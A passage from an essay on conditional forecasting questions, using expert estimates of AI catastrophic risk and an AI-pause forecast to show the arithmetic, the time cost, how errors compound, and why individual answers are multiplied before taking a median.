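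Forecasters already use conditional questions, though usually with fewer conditions. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how likely AI is to kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period by 2050. The median expert put the chance at 1% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 5% if it is rapid. The median forecast for cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031 was $46 billion with slow progress and $70 billion with rapid progress. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from LLMs*, a study by the institute, found that experts' median estimate of the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI met certain benchmarks.

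These forecasts depend on capability alone. To extend them to all three measures, the institute would have to ask what happens if progress is rapid, the weights are public and a named protection has failed, all at once. It would also need the probability of each condition. For example, Sentinel, a group that publishes forecasts of global risks, gives a 5.2% chance that the US Senate will pause AI development before 2029 without a treaty with China, and 19% with one. If a treaty has a 10% chance, the overall probability of a pause is 0.9 × 5.2% + 0.1 × 19%, or about 6.6%. The gap between 5.2% and 19% doesn't show how much more likely a treaty would make a pause, because a frightening accident could lead to both.

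Conditional questions take more of the forecasters' time. In the hospital example, a panel that wants a separate figure for each measure as well as the combination needs the three questions in the table and a fourth about the hospitals without any conditions. If each question takes a forecaster 20 minutes, a panel of 50 people will spend about 17 hours more than it would on three separate questions. A panel generally needs seven questions to get a probability for every combination of three yes-or-no events, and 15 questions for four events.

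Errors also build up. If each answer in the table could be wrong by 0.1 in either direction, the result could be anywhere from 0.17 to 0.43. The final question will be hard to learn from because nobody can score it unless both conditions come true, which has a probability of 0.40 in the example.

A panel should multiply each person's answers before taking a median. Suppose three people answer two questions in sequence with 0.9 and 0.1, 0.5 and 0.5, and 0.1 and 0.9. The median answer to each question is 0.5, so multiplying the medians gives 0.25. The three people's own products are 0.09, 0.25 and 0.09, with a median of 0.09. Similarly, the Forecasting Research Institute estimated AI's share of all catastrophic risk by calculating the share for each respondent and then taking the median.

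A panel can catch some mistakes by also asking directly for the probability of the combination. If a forecaster gives 0.10 but her sequence of answers implies 0.28, she can go back through the steps to find the one she no longer believes.
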